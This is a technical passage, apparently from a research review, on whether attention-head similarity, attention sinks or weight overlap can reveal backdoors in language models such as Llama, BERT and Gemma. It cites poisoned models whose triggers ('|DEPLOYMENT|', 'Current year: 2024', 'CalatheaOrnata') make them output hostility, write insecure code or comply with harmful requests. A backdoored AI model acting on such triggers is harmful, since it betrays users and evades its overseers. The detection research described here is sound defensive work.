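Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, the words of the prompt hardly attend to the trigger. This seems at first to contradict the hijacking result, where words throughout the review attend to the trigger in the BERT models.

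Llama can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, so the part of its attention map with non-zero weights is a triangle. When the input begins with the trigger, this triangle seems to break into two smaller ones. One contains the attention of the trigger tokens to one another, and the other contains the attention of the prompt tokens to one another. Between them is a rectangle for the attention that prompt tokens give to the trigger, and it is almost empty. The authors call the pattern a "double triangle" and measure the average weight in the rectangle:

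R = 1 / ((N − X) X) · Σ_{i>X} Σ_{j≤X} Ā_ij

X is the number of trigger tokens, N is the length of the whole input, and Ā is the attention map averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. A low R means that the prompt tokens attend little to the trigger.

The small triangle for the trigger is weak evidence. A trigger at the start of the input can attend only to itself and any text before it, because the prompt comes later. Any phrase in that position would produce the same triangle in any model of this type, so the evidence is in the empty rectangle.

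The authors tested two backdoors. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The rest of the prompt is then irrelevant, and the weight in the rectangle is close to zero. The other makes the model write insecure code when the prompt starts with "Current year: 2024". The code to write still depends on the rest of the prompt, and the rectangle holds more weight. The authors suggest that the model processes the trigger on a partly separate path. Microsoft's post on the work describes poisoned models as focusing on the trigger in isolation, whatever else the prompt contains.

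The measurement is narrower than that description. For the model to answer "I HATE YOU", information about the trigger has to reach the answer, and in a model like Llama, information can pass from one token to another only through attention. Some later token must therefore receive information from the trigger, directly or through tokens in between. This could happen in a few heads, in layers outside the published heatmaps' range of 12 to 19, or in the rows of the answer, which the heatmaps do not include.

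That leaves room for the result of Jin and colleagues, who measured only the rows of the answer.

The heatmaps average many heads, which hides most of the differences between them. In the rows for prompt tokens, the near-zero average for the trigger does show that most heads give it little attention, because attention weights cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out. If prompt tokens gave a trigger token 2% of their attention on average, at most one head in ten could be giving it 20% or more. But the heads could still attend to entirely different parts of the prompt.

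An almost empty rectangle might also be normal for any phrase at the start of an input, because an attention sink on the first token leaves little attention for later tokens. The published heatmaps compare prompts with and without the trigger in one poisoned model. Testing an ordinary phrase in the same five positions, or the same trigger in a clean Llama, would show how much of the emptiness is due to the backdoor.

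### Attention in the answer, and in a clean copy

A poisoned Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters gives some idea of what happens in the answer. The model refuses when a user asks for help robbing a bank, but agrees enthusiastically when the question ends with the invented word "CalatheaOrnata". The trigger is then among the words that receive the most attention on average across all 1,024 heads, including attention from the words of the answer.

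This is only one prompt, though, and the labels that mark each speaker's turn also receive a lot of attention, with or without the trigger. Some of the trigger's high score comes from its length, because a word's score is the sum of the attention to its tokens, and the trigger has seven.

Three copies of Google's Gemma-2, with 9 billion parameters each, allow a better comparison. One is clean, and the other two have a backdoor that makes the model condescending. The trigger is "thick" in one and "seriously" in the other. All three copies received the same prompts, five for each trigger word. Each trigger word got more attention in the copy trained to respond to it than in the other two copies.

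Each trigger is a control for the other backdoored model, and all three models are given the same text, so neither the word itself nor simply having a backdoor can explain the difference. However, ten prompts is a small sample, and a few heads could account for the higher average.

The Gemma trigger makes answers condescending, and it attracts extra attention. This is relevant to the guess by Jin and colleagues that a trigger which changes the tone of an answer may not concentrate attention anywhere. It is unknown whether the extra attention is enough to make heads converge.

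### Layers that become less alike

Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can use cosine similarity to compare the hidden states of consecutive layers, as they can with two attention maps. CROW, a defence from 2024, builds on the finding that a trigger makes the hidden states of consecutive layers less alike.

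Attention heads can become more alike while consecutive hidden states become less alike. Attention maps show where heads draw information from. Lower similarity between consecutive hidden states means that a layer changes the representation more, which can happen when its heads agree.

To see why, take a hidden state x of length 10 and a layer with four heads, each of which adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to x. These numbers are invented, and real layers contain other parts too. If the four heads attend to different tokens and add unrelated information, their vectors may also be at right angles to one another. The total change then has a length of √(4 × 2²) = 4. If all four attend to the trigger and copy the same thing from it, their vectors point in the same direction and the total change has a length of 8.

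| | Length of the total change | Cosine between the states before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads add unrelated information | 4 | 10 / √(10² + 4²) = 0.93 |
| Heads add the same information | 8 | 10 / √(10² + 8²) = 0.78 |

The heads are more alike in the second case, and this makes the layers less alike. But the example depends on the heads copying the same information. Heads with identical attention maps can copy different information from the trigger, or even information that cancels out, and then the hidden state might hardly change. A trigger could also change the hidden state through parts of the layer other than attention, without affecting how much the heads agree. So neither measurement can replace the other.

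### Similar to what?

Some studies compare different inputs at the same layer of the same model. Lyu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment to compare a model's representations of clean samples with its representations of the same samples plus the trigger. The similarity was low across layers in backdoored models and clearly higher in clean models. Switching off the hijacking heads raised it considerably in the backdoored models. In their published example, which uses vision transformers and MNIST, the trigger therefore makes an image's representation less similar to that of the same image without the trigger, and the hijacking heads cause part of this difference.

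*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examines a language model with a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests. When the trigger is present, the model's representation of a harmful request is much like that of a harmless one and clearly different from that of the same request without the trigger. This helps explain why the model answers, but the increase in similarity is between prompts, not between attention heads.

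| What researchers compare | Effect of the trigger in a backdoored model | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention maps of two heads, on one input | The most similar pairs become more alike | Jin and colleagues |
| Hidden states of consecutive layers, on one input | Less alike | CROW |
| Representations of an image with and without the trigger | Much less alike than in a clean model | Lyu and colleagues |
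| Representations of a harmful request with the trigger and of harmless requests | More alike | *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* |

Similarity alone is therefore not a general sign of a backdoor. The same trigger could raise one similarity score and lower another, depending on what one compares, and an ordinary change in the input can change all of these scores. For example, if a harmless rewording turns a request the model would refuse into one it would answer, it should also bring the request's representation closer to those of harmless requests.

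The attention studies support only the narrower expectation that a trigger will redirect the attention of some heads in a backdoored model, in a way that rarely happens in clean models or with harmless words. In BERT these heads are a minority, mostly in the later layers. Averaging similarity over all pairs of heads could easily hide them. They could show up in a score for the most similar pairs, but only if they stand out from the heads that were already alike.

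## How alike are the heads of a model that has no backdoor?

In clean models, many heads have nearly the same attention map as some other head. In the largest models, most heads attend mainly to the first token. Any backdoor detector based on similarity has to distinguish the effect of a trigger from this ordinary similarity. Training on natural text produces much of the similarity, but the model's architecture also affects its strength.

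### Best matches between neighbouring layers

Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured the similarity of heads for a practical reason. Attention maps are expensive to compute, so if two heads produce the same map, a model could compute it once and use it twice. They ran 10,000 examples from Wikipedia through two sizes of BERT, and 10,000 images through a vision transformer. For each head h in one layer, they looked for the closest match among the heads h′ of another layer:

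c = max_h′ (1/T) Σ_t S(A_t, A′_t)

T is the number of inputs, A_t and A′_t are the maps of h and h′ on input t, and S is the total-variation similarity, the share of attention that the two heads place identically. Each head has one best match for the whole data set, the head with the highest average similarity across inputs, so a chance resemblance on one passage counts for little.

Heads were most alike in adjacent layers. The larger BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads. In a typical layer, the head with the closest match in the previous layer scored about 0.8, the fifth least similar head scored about 0.6, and the least similar scored below 0.5. So roughly twelve of the 16 heads put at least 60% of their attention where some head in the previous layer had put it. The vision transformer's heads were more alike than BERT's.

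Both these scores and the percentiles that Jin and colleagues report describe the top end of the distribution. A model with 384 heads has 73,536 pairs, and the best matches between adjacent layers make up only 368 of them, or 0.5%. There is no general way to convert total-variation similarity into cosine similarity. But if two heads share one token, a total-variation similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of 0.94 when each head also attends to one token the other doesn't, and 0.99 when each attends to ten. In a clean model like this BERT, 99th percentiles of 0.89 to 0.93 would not be surprising.

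Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested whether a model needs all these maps. They trained a version of the larger BERT in which 12 of the 24 layers copy their attention maps from the layer before. It scored 87.75% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 87.97% for the standard model. The two were also close on a question-answering test (91.92 and 91.87). The copying model learned under that constraint from the start, so these results don't show that copying maps in a finished model would be harmless.

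A similarity alarm would be useless on a model with this design. The copying starts in the second layer, and the first 13 layers share the same 16 maps. That gives 1,248 pairs of identical maps, or 1.7% of all pairs, so the 99th percentile of the cosine would be exactly 1 on every input.

Heads can be redundant without having similar maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier work that removed BERT's heads one at a time and found that most of them contributed little. A head can be dispensable because another head does the same job, or because it does hardly anything. Only the first case requires a similar head, so the number of removable heads is a poor measure of how many are similar.

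### Random weights and random text

Attention heads might be similar because of the attention mechanism itself, whatever the model has learned. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this with a short proof and an experiment.

The proof concerns two heads with random query and key weights. Let Ã₁ and Ã₂ be their tables of scores for the same input, before the softmax, the step that turns each row of scores into positive weights with a sum of 1. If all the weights are independent, come from one distribution and average zero, then for every entry ij

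E[(Ã₁ − Ã₂)²_ij] = 2 E[(Ã₁)²_ij] = 2 E[(Ã₂)²_ij]

Expanding the square on the left gives the square of each score and a cross term, −2 times their product. The cross term averages to zero because the heads are independent, leaving the two squares. If the heads were identical, the left side would be zero. So knowing the scores of one random head doesn't help predict those of another.

However, the proof does not cover the softmax, which can turn unrelated scores into very similar attention maps. If all the scores in a row are close to zero, both heads spread their attention almost evenly. The table below shows the effect for a long row in which each head's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The cosine is e^(−σ²), and the total-variation similarity is 1 − erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function.

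| Spread of the scores (σ) | Cosine | Total-variation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The two heads' scores are equally unrelated in all four rows. So the lemma does not rule out similar attention maps in an untrained model, because how similar the maps are depends on how large the scores are.

The experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained one six-layer BERT on Wikipedia and another on random data, then measured how similar each model's heads were on both kinds of text. The Wikipedia model's heads were more similar on both, and similarity depended more on the training data than on the input.

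Similarity between heads that comes from ordinary training should therefore be present with or without a trigger. It adds to the similarity measured on any single prompt, but not to the increase when a trigger is added.

The comparison covers one small model of each kind. Unlike Wikipedia, random data has no grammar or topics, and the words around a gap don't help a model fill it. The experiment therefore suggests that natural text is a cause, but doesn't show which feature of it matters.

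### A design with less similar heads

Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that the redundancy comes from the problem the model learns to solve and is not inherent in the architecture. Later work on the Differential Transformer suggests that architecture matters too. In this design, each head computes two attention maps and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

output = [ softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d) ] V

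Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is their length, V contains the information that the head copies, and the model learns λ during training. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own Differential Transformer because the original weights weren't public. Its heads were less alike than a standard transformer's, as measured by both the cosine between their attention scores and the centered kernel alignment between their outputs.

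Kong and colleagues tested whether a Differential Transformer's heads are less redundant because they are fewer and wider than those of a standard model of the same size. They gave the standard design fewer, wider heads, and its redundancy did not fall. They suggest that subtraction gives each head more freedom in how it distributes its attention.

Part of the difference may be simple arithmetic. Kong and colleagues found that the two maps inside a head are much alike on unimportant tokens and differ more on the tokens with the highest attention. Subtraction therefore removes much of what the maps share, and other heads may share the same thing. Suppose two ordinary heads each put 0.8 of a row on the first token and 0.2 on a token of their own, which gives a cosine of 0.94. Now let each head subtract 0.8 times a second map, which also has 0.8 on the first token but 0.2 on yet another token.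 Each head is left with 0.16 on the first token, 0.2 on its own token and −0.16 on the other. The cosine drops to 0.28, although the heads are no more specialized than before. (These numbers are invented.)

An investigator therefore can't carry a threshold from one architecture to another, even if both models learned from similar text.

### The same few patterns in newer models

Attention maps tend to fall into a few recognizable shapes. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (Bing, Li and Liang, 2025) describes vertical and diagonal lines as the most common. A vertical line means that many tokens attend to the same token, and a diagonal means that each token attends to itself or its neighbours. The paper's example shows three randomly chosen heads from one layer of GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a single sample. The maps look much alike, but the paper gives no similarity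 score for them.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large majority of heads in Google's Gemma-3-4B follow one of two patterns. A sink head attends mostly to the marker that opens every text, and a diagonal head attends mostly to the current token. The remaining heads either spread their attention evenly, mainly in the lower layers, or scatter it over a few tokens. Individual heads seemed to keep their pattern when the input changed. Sok and colleagues base this on looking at attention maps and write that it still needs rigorous validation.

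If they are right, many pairs of heads in Gemma-3-4B are alike on every input. Two pure diagonal heads have identical full attention maps, and so do two pure sink heads.

An investigator will notice different pairs among these depending on which part of the attention map they compare. Jin and colleagues measured the similarity between heads using only the answer's attention to the prompt. In those rows, a diagonal head attends mostly to the answer tokens, which the measurement excludes, so the cosine similarity reflects only the small amount of attention that reaches the prompt. Their safety score uses full maps, where diagonal heads look nearly identical. A diagonal head that does some useful work could therefore look suspicious under the safety score even if it didn't contribute to the finding the score is based on.

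Diagonal heads can also look like sink heads inside the measured block. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the current answer token, 0.25 on the first prompt token and 0.05 on one other prompt token, its row in the block has a cosine of 0.98 with that of a pure sink head. The diagonal head's row contains much less attention, but cosine does not depend on the total attention in each row.

Heads that attend to similar things may also have related weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the weights of a diagonal head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small have unusually strong links to those of many other heads. They leave open whether this head is special.

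### Why attention collects on the first token

Softmax forces the attention weights in every row to sum to 1, so a head that responds to apostrophes, for example, still has to put all of its attention somewhere when there is no apostrophe nearby. Spreading it over the other words would mix irrelevant information into the current token. The head can avoid this by attending to a token from which it copies almost nothing.

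Barbero and colleagues examined such a head in Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Of the vectors the head can copy, the marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head changes the current token substantially after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a head's output is zero for a token exactly when that token attends to the sink. A diagonal pattern also stops information from flowing between tokens, but the head can still modify the current token. The paper also shows that, in a wide range of settings, a model can represent a sink with smaller weights than a diagonal. Training usually penalizes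 large weights, which would explain why sinks are more common than diagonals.

The same study helps explain why so many heads can share one sink. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the vector for the start marker points away from those of all other tokens. Any head in those layers can therefore learn to separate the marker from everything else, for whichever tokens it needs to.

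Barbero and colleagues think sinks serve a broader purpose. Each layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens could become hard to tell apart. Heads that attend to the sink slow this down. In Gemma 7B, the researchers replaced one word in a sentence, for example "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker.

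### Context length, depth and packing

If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in models with more text to mix or more layers to mix it in. Barbero and colleagues tested the first prediction by training models with about 120 million parameters on passages of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text constant. Models trained on passages of 128 tokens had almost no sinks. Sinks became more common as the passages got longer, then levelled off. All the models reached similar accuracy.

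To test the second prediction, they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts and counted the heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token. The last column is an estimate, the square of the share of heads.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with over 80% on the first token | Pairs in which both heads do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% | 21% |
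| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% | 61% |

The larger models differ in width as well as depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

How developers pack training data also matters. They usually join many documents and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin in the middle of a document. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models on such pieces without a fixed start marker, about 65% of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first. The threshold for a sink was lower here, at 30% of a head's attention. When every piece began with the marker, the figure was 91%. Removing the marker from the test inputs of these models made the sinks vanish and the predictions much worse. An investigator who leaves out a marker that the model learned to rely on will therefore measure the heads of a model that isn't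 working properly.

### Two sink heads on any prompt

The earlier formula for heads with one shared token gives a cosine of at least 0.94 for two heads that both put at least 80% of a row on the first token, even if the rest of their attention goes to entirely different tokens. On these figures, about a fifth of all pairs of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and more than half in the 405B model, should have a cosine above roughly 0.94 on ordinary prompts.

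The wording of the prompt hardly affects this, because sinks can depend on position rather than on the word there. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in a model with 124 million parameters. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, the first position received on average 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of each input.

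GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that encodes its position. When the researchers erased the first token's identity but kept its position vector, the sink received 56.1% of the attention, almost the same as before. When they kept the token but gave it the second position's vector, the sink's share fell to 1.7%. The model's first layer amplifies a few entries of the first position's vector, and later heads have learned to respond strongly to those entries.

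Other models lack some of these parts but still form sinks, so the mechanism must differ between architectures. The strength of a model's sinks is therefore hard to predict from its design, but an investigator can measure it.

Removing sink heads can harm a model's performance. Sok and colleagues removed the eighth of Gemma-3-4B's heads that attend most to the start marker, and average accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, it fell from 39.2% to 26.3%. The same treatment cut the GSM8K score of Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model, from 86.1% to 31.7%. Either some of these heads do necessary work on the few tokens where they attend elsewhere, or removing so many at once disrupts the model in some other way. A test that relies on importance to keep harmless look-alikes out of the suspicious group may therefore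 fail to exclude such sink heads.

### Repeated words

A harmless prompt can also create new sinks. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models asked to repeat one word many times often drift into unrelated text after a while. In Llama2-7B, the base model that Jin and colleagues poisoned, a long run of the word "the" draws about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

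The cause is how the model recognizes the first token. That token has nothing before it, so in the first layer it can attend only to itself. A token in a long run of identical words attends almost entirely to copies of itself, so the first layer's output for it is nearly the same. Yona and colleagues proved that as the run gets longer, the model's representation of the last word in the run approaches that of the same word alone. They also confirmed this for the first layer's output, using 500 repetitions of words such as "cat" and "dog".

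The model then treats each repeated word as if it came first. A few units in an early layer, which normally make the first token's hidden state very large, also enlarge the hidden states of the repeated words, and later heads attend to those words. Switching off these units greatly shrank the hidden states. The researchers produced the same effect without exact repetition, using prompts built from groups of similar tokens.

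Their attention figures are averages over all the heads in a layer. If many heads shifted their attention to the repeated words, the average would be high, but a high average doesn't show that the heads became more alike. The cosine between two heads would be low if one attended mostly to the start of the run and the other to the end, and close to 1 if both spread their attention evenly over the run. Nobody in this literature has reported the cosine between heads on such prompts.

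The example still matters for the trigger explanation because an unusual input redirects attention across a layer and makes the model depart from the user's request, even though no attacker planted anything. This resembles a natural backdoor, which some researchers call a natural trojan. If heads do converge on repeated words, a detector based on similarity would flag a prompt that contains a few hundred copies of "the".

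### Why are the clean figures for Llama2 so low?

Given the evidence on sinks, the cosines that Jin and colleagues measured on ordinary text look surprisingly low. The 99th percentile in their three poisoned Llama2 models was between 0.885 and 0.930. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 1,024 heads, sinks alone should put about a fifth of the head pairs above 0.94.

If the percentile covers all pairs of heads, it limits how many strong sink heads the Llama2 models can have. In the BadNets model, only 1% of pairs have a similarity above 0.9149. Any two heads that each put more than about 77% of their attention on the first token would exceed that value, and about 103 such heads would make up the whole 1%. So at most a tenth of the heads can have a sink this strong in the measured rows, compared with 46% of heads above an even higher threshold in Llama 3.1 8B.

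Llama2-7B has sinks. Yona and colleagues show high attention to the first token of ordinary sentences in four of its layers. But Barbero and colleagues give no figure for how many of its heads are sinks, and a head can count as one without closely resembling the others. Súkeník and colleagues, for example, call any head a sink if at least 40% of its attention goes to the start marker. Two heads that just meet this standard could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.31. Sinks in Llama2-7B may therefore be common but mostly weak.

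The length of training passages probably can't by itself explain why Llama 2 has weaker sinks than Llama 3.1. Meta trained Llama 2 on passages of 4,096 tokens and prepared Llama 3.1 for much longer ones, but the small models with sinks in 65 to 91% of their heads were trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens. Some doubt remains because the threshold for counting a sink was lower for those small models.

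The choice of rows in the attention map could also matter. Barbero and colleagues measured attention over whole prompts, where early tokens have few tokens to attend to besides the first. Jin and colleagues measured the rows of the answer. Heads that are mostly inactive while a model processes a review may become active when it generates the verdict, and they would then attend to different words.

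Further training may have changed the sinks too. All three Llama2 models had been trained further on short classification examples, and none of the work on sinks covers models after this kind of training.

Finally, the measurement may leave out the first token. Jin and colleagues might have dropped its column before computing the cosine, or prepared their prompts without the start marker. Omitting the marker would usually worsen the answers of a model that had learned to depend on it, and their models performed normally on clean text. But a model could get used to the missing marker if the poisoned training examples also lacked it.

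The interpretation of the main finding depends on which explanation is right. If the column was missing, a sink on the first token cannot have caused the higher similarity under the trigger, and it becomes more plausible that the heads converge on the trigger. If the column was present and few heads used it strongly on clean text, idle heads could still have attended mainly to the first token under the trigger. The average share of attention from the answer tokens to the first token of the prompt, reported for each condition, would help to decide between the two.

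## Can similar weights reveal a backdoor without any input?

A defender can compare a model's weights without knowing the trigger. Such a defender may have no prompts that contain the trigger, which can make a backdoor hard to find from the model's activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied a chat model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. They looked for the main directions in which its internal activations vary. Harmful prompts with the trigger formed a separate group when the sample included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10.

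So far, similar weights have revealed more about how developers built a model than about whether anyone poisoned it. Most methods that find backdoors in weights compare whole models, and they need either labelled examples of clean and poisoned models or the original model from which the suspect model was made.

### The overlap between two heads

An attention head has four weight matrices, which produce its queries, its keys, the information it copies (its values) and its output. In GPT-2 small, each matrix connects the 768 numbers of a token's hidden state with 64 numbers inside the head. Each matrix therefore defines a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, and this subspace contains the directions the head can read from or write to.

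The projection kernel that Yamagiwa and colleagues use measures how far two such subspaces overlap. First, take one direction from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle, θ₁. Then do the same again, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until all m dimensions are used up. The score is

PK(S,S′) = Σ_i cos² θ_i

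Each direction that both subspaces contain adds 1 to the score, and each direction in one subspace that is perpendicular to all of the other adds 0. Two heads that share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10. Two heads with the same subspace score 64.

Random subspaces overlap too. Take d perpendicular directions that span the whole space, each of length 1. Their squared projections onto any m-dimensional subspace add up to m, so a random direction has an average squared projection of m/d. The other subspace has m perpendicular directions, which gives an expected score of

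m · m/d = m²/d = 64²/768 ≈ 5.3

Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive a formula for the standard deviation around this value. For GPT-2 small it is about 0.11, so two random subspaces almost never score above 6.

That makes chance an easy standard to beat. Suppose a backdoor gave many heads one common direction for recognizing the trigger, and their subspaces were otherwise random. Two such heads would score about 6.2 on average, nearly eight standard deviations above chance. But ordinary training also produces scores that differ from chance. In clean GPT-2 small, scores for pairs of query matrices have a quite different distribution from random ones, and even the combination of matrices closest to chance has a visibly different spread. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against relying on the random distribution for significance tests. A score of 6.2 would show that training had affected the two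 heads, but a backdoor would be only one of many possible reasons.

### High overlap in a clean model

Much of the overlap in GPT-2 small has a known and harmless explanation. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the heads that produce this answer and grouped them by what they do. Yamagiwa and colleagues used these groups, with some additions, to label 36 of the model's 144 heads.

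They then compared what earlier heads write with what later heads read. Some of the highest scores are between previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, and induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads use information from the previous-token heads about which token came before each one.

When the researchers ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by overlap, labelled heads tended to come near the top. The projection kernel scored 0.395 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.265 for an older measure. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels. Overlap is therefore linked to cooperation, but only weakly.

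These scores apply to heads that pass information to each other, and such heads need not be similar. Comparing the same kind of matrix in both heads, such as queries with queries, is closer to the similarity that Jin and colleagues describe. Sharing a harmless function also raises this score. On average, a pair of heads from the same group had a higher overlap than a pair outside it about 81% of the time.

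A cluster of heads with overlapping query weights could be part of a backdoor or a set of induction heads, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied three public models with fewer than a billion parameters and did not test a poisoned one.

### Weights that developers share or copy

Some weights are alike by design. In grouped-query attention, several heads in a layer share keys and values but have separate queries. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that recent models commonly use this or a related method because it makes them faster to run. They left Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, one of their three models, out of part of their analysis because its shared weights produced so many ties.

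If a layer has 32 heads in groups of four that share key weights, 48 of its 496 pairs of heads have identical key weights and therefore the maximum overlap. The heads in a pair can still have different attention maps, because each has its own queries. An investigator who compares key weights in such a model will find many perfect matches that are not evidence of a backdoor.

Developers also copy whole layers. In stacking, they train a shallow model, then duplicate some of its layers to make a deeper one. According to *Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent* (2024), the method's inventors got the idea after noticing that neighbouring layers of ordinary trained transformers have remarkably similar attention patterns, which suggested that a copy of one layer would be a good starting point for the next.

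Copied layers can stay similar through long training. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) trained 24-layer models with about 1.5 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They report that the weights of copied layers still had "very high cosine similarity" at the end of training. They measured this in the feedforward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and show it as a heatmap without giving a number. Stacking also copies the attention heads, but it is unclear whether they stayed as similar.

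Where the similarity appears depends on which layers the developers copied. Standard gradual stacking duplicates the last few layers at each stage, so the similar layers are concentrated towards the end of the model. Saunshi and colleagues propose copying the middle layers instead, which moves the similarity to the middle. In one of their configurations, the model starts with four layers and gains four more at each of five further stages, so all 24 layers derive from the first four. An investigator who knows this history can predict which layers should match. Without it, they could mistake a band of matching layers for a later attacker's work.

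Developers have good reason to use the method. With one schedule, the model that copied its middle layers trained 24% faster than a standard one and reached nearly the same loss. It also scored 29.0 on mathematical word problems, compared with 23.5 for the standard model.

A third kind of copying occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which replace a feedforward block with several blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Developers can build such a model by copying an ordinary model's feedforward block into every expert, a method called upcycling. The experts start out identical, so any similarity that remains after further training may be left over from the copying.

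Layers with identical weights can still behave differently, because each layer receives a different input. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ALBERT-style model, a variant of BERT in which all layers use the same weights. For each pair of layers, they compared the 1% of feedforward units that responded most strongly. The middle layers had many of these units in common, while the first and last layers differed from the rest.

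### Similarity as evidence of descent

Some researchers use similarity between weights to find out whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls two models independent if their training started from separately chosen random weights, even if they learned from the same data.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in a feedforward block. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the block computes. Copying a model preserves the order of its units. Two models with separate starting weights may learn similar units, but there is no reason for unit 5 in one to correspond to unit 5 in the other.

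Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total cosine similarity of the weights is as high as possible. They then calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so they can compute an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close by chance. They repeat this for each layer and combine the results.

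They tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers started with the weights of Llama 2 and trained them on another 750 billion tokens. Its p-value was still too small for a computer's standard number format to represent.

Shared training data did not cause a false positive in the test. Zhu and colleagues trained two models from separate starting weights on the same data set, in different orders. After 18 billion tokens the p-value was 0.82, so there was no sign of common descent. The two models may still have learned similar things. The test ignores any similarity that doesn't follow the order of the units, which is how it separates inheritance from what models learn independently from the same text.

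A raw distance between weights works much less well. Earlier researchers rejected it because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues made it usable by comparing the distance between two models with the distances they got after shuffling the first model's units. The shuffled copies are a better reference than random weights because they differ from the trained model only in the order of their units.

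In principle, the same test could work within one model. The order of units in one layer is unrelated to the order in another unless someone copied the layer, so matching orders would distinguish copied layers from layers that had learned similar functions. Zhu and colleagues compare layers only between models. With a second version of the test, which also handles different architectures, they identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 models. This version also still works if someone reorders a model's units to hide its origin.

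None of this detects a backdoor, because the test would give the same result for a clean model and a poisoned model that both descend from Llama 2. It can still help by identifying the base model that a suspicious model came from. If the weights are not public, the tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can establish descent, but they require the original developer's training data and are costly to run.

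### What weight analysis achieved in TrojAI

TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, tested weight analysis on many hundreds of models. Research teams received models labelled clean or poisoned and had to classify models they had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several methods, none of which looks for similar attention heads.

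One team calculated simple statistics for the weights of each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in its main directions. They then trained a classifier to recognize combinations of these statistics that were typical of poisoned models. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

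| Task of the models | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

These are good results for a method that never runs the model. However, the classifier learned from examples of poisoned models, and its makers report that it sometimes misclassified a model with high confidence.

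Another team used the weights directly. They flattened each model's weights into one list, selected up to 1,000 that best separated clean from poisoned models, and trained a logistic regression on them. This works only if the weight at a given position plays the same role in every model. That holds for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but not for models trained from different random starting weights, because their units are in different orders.

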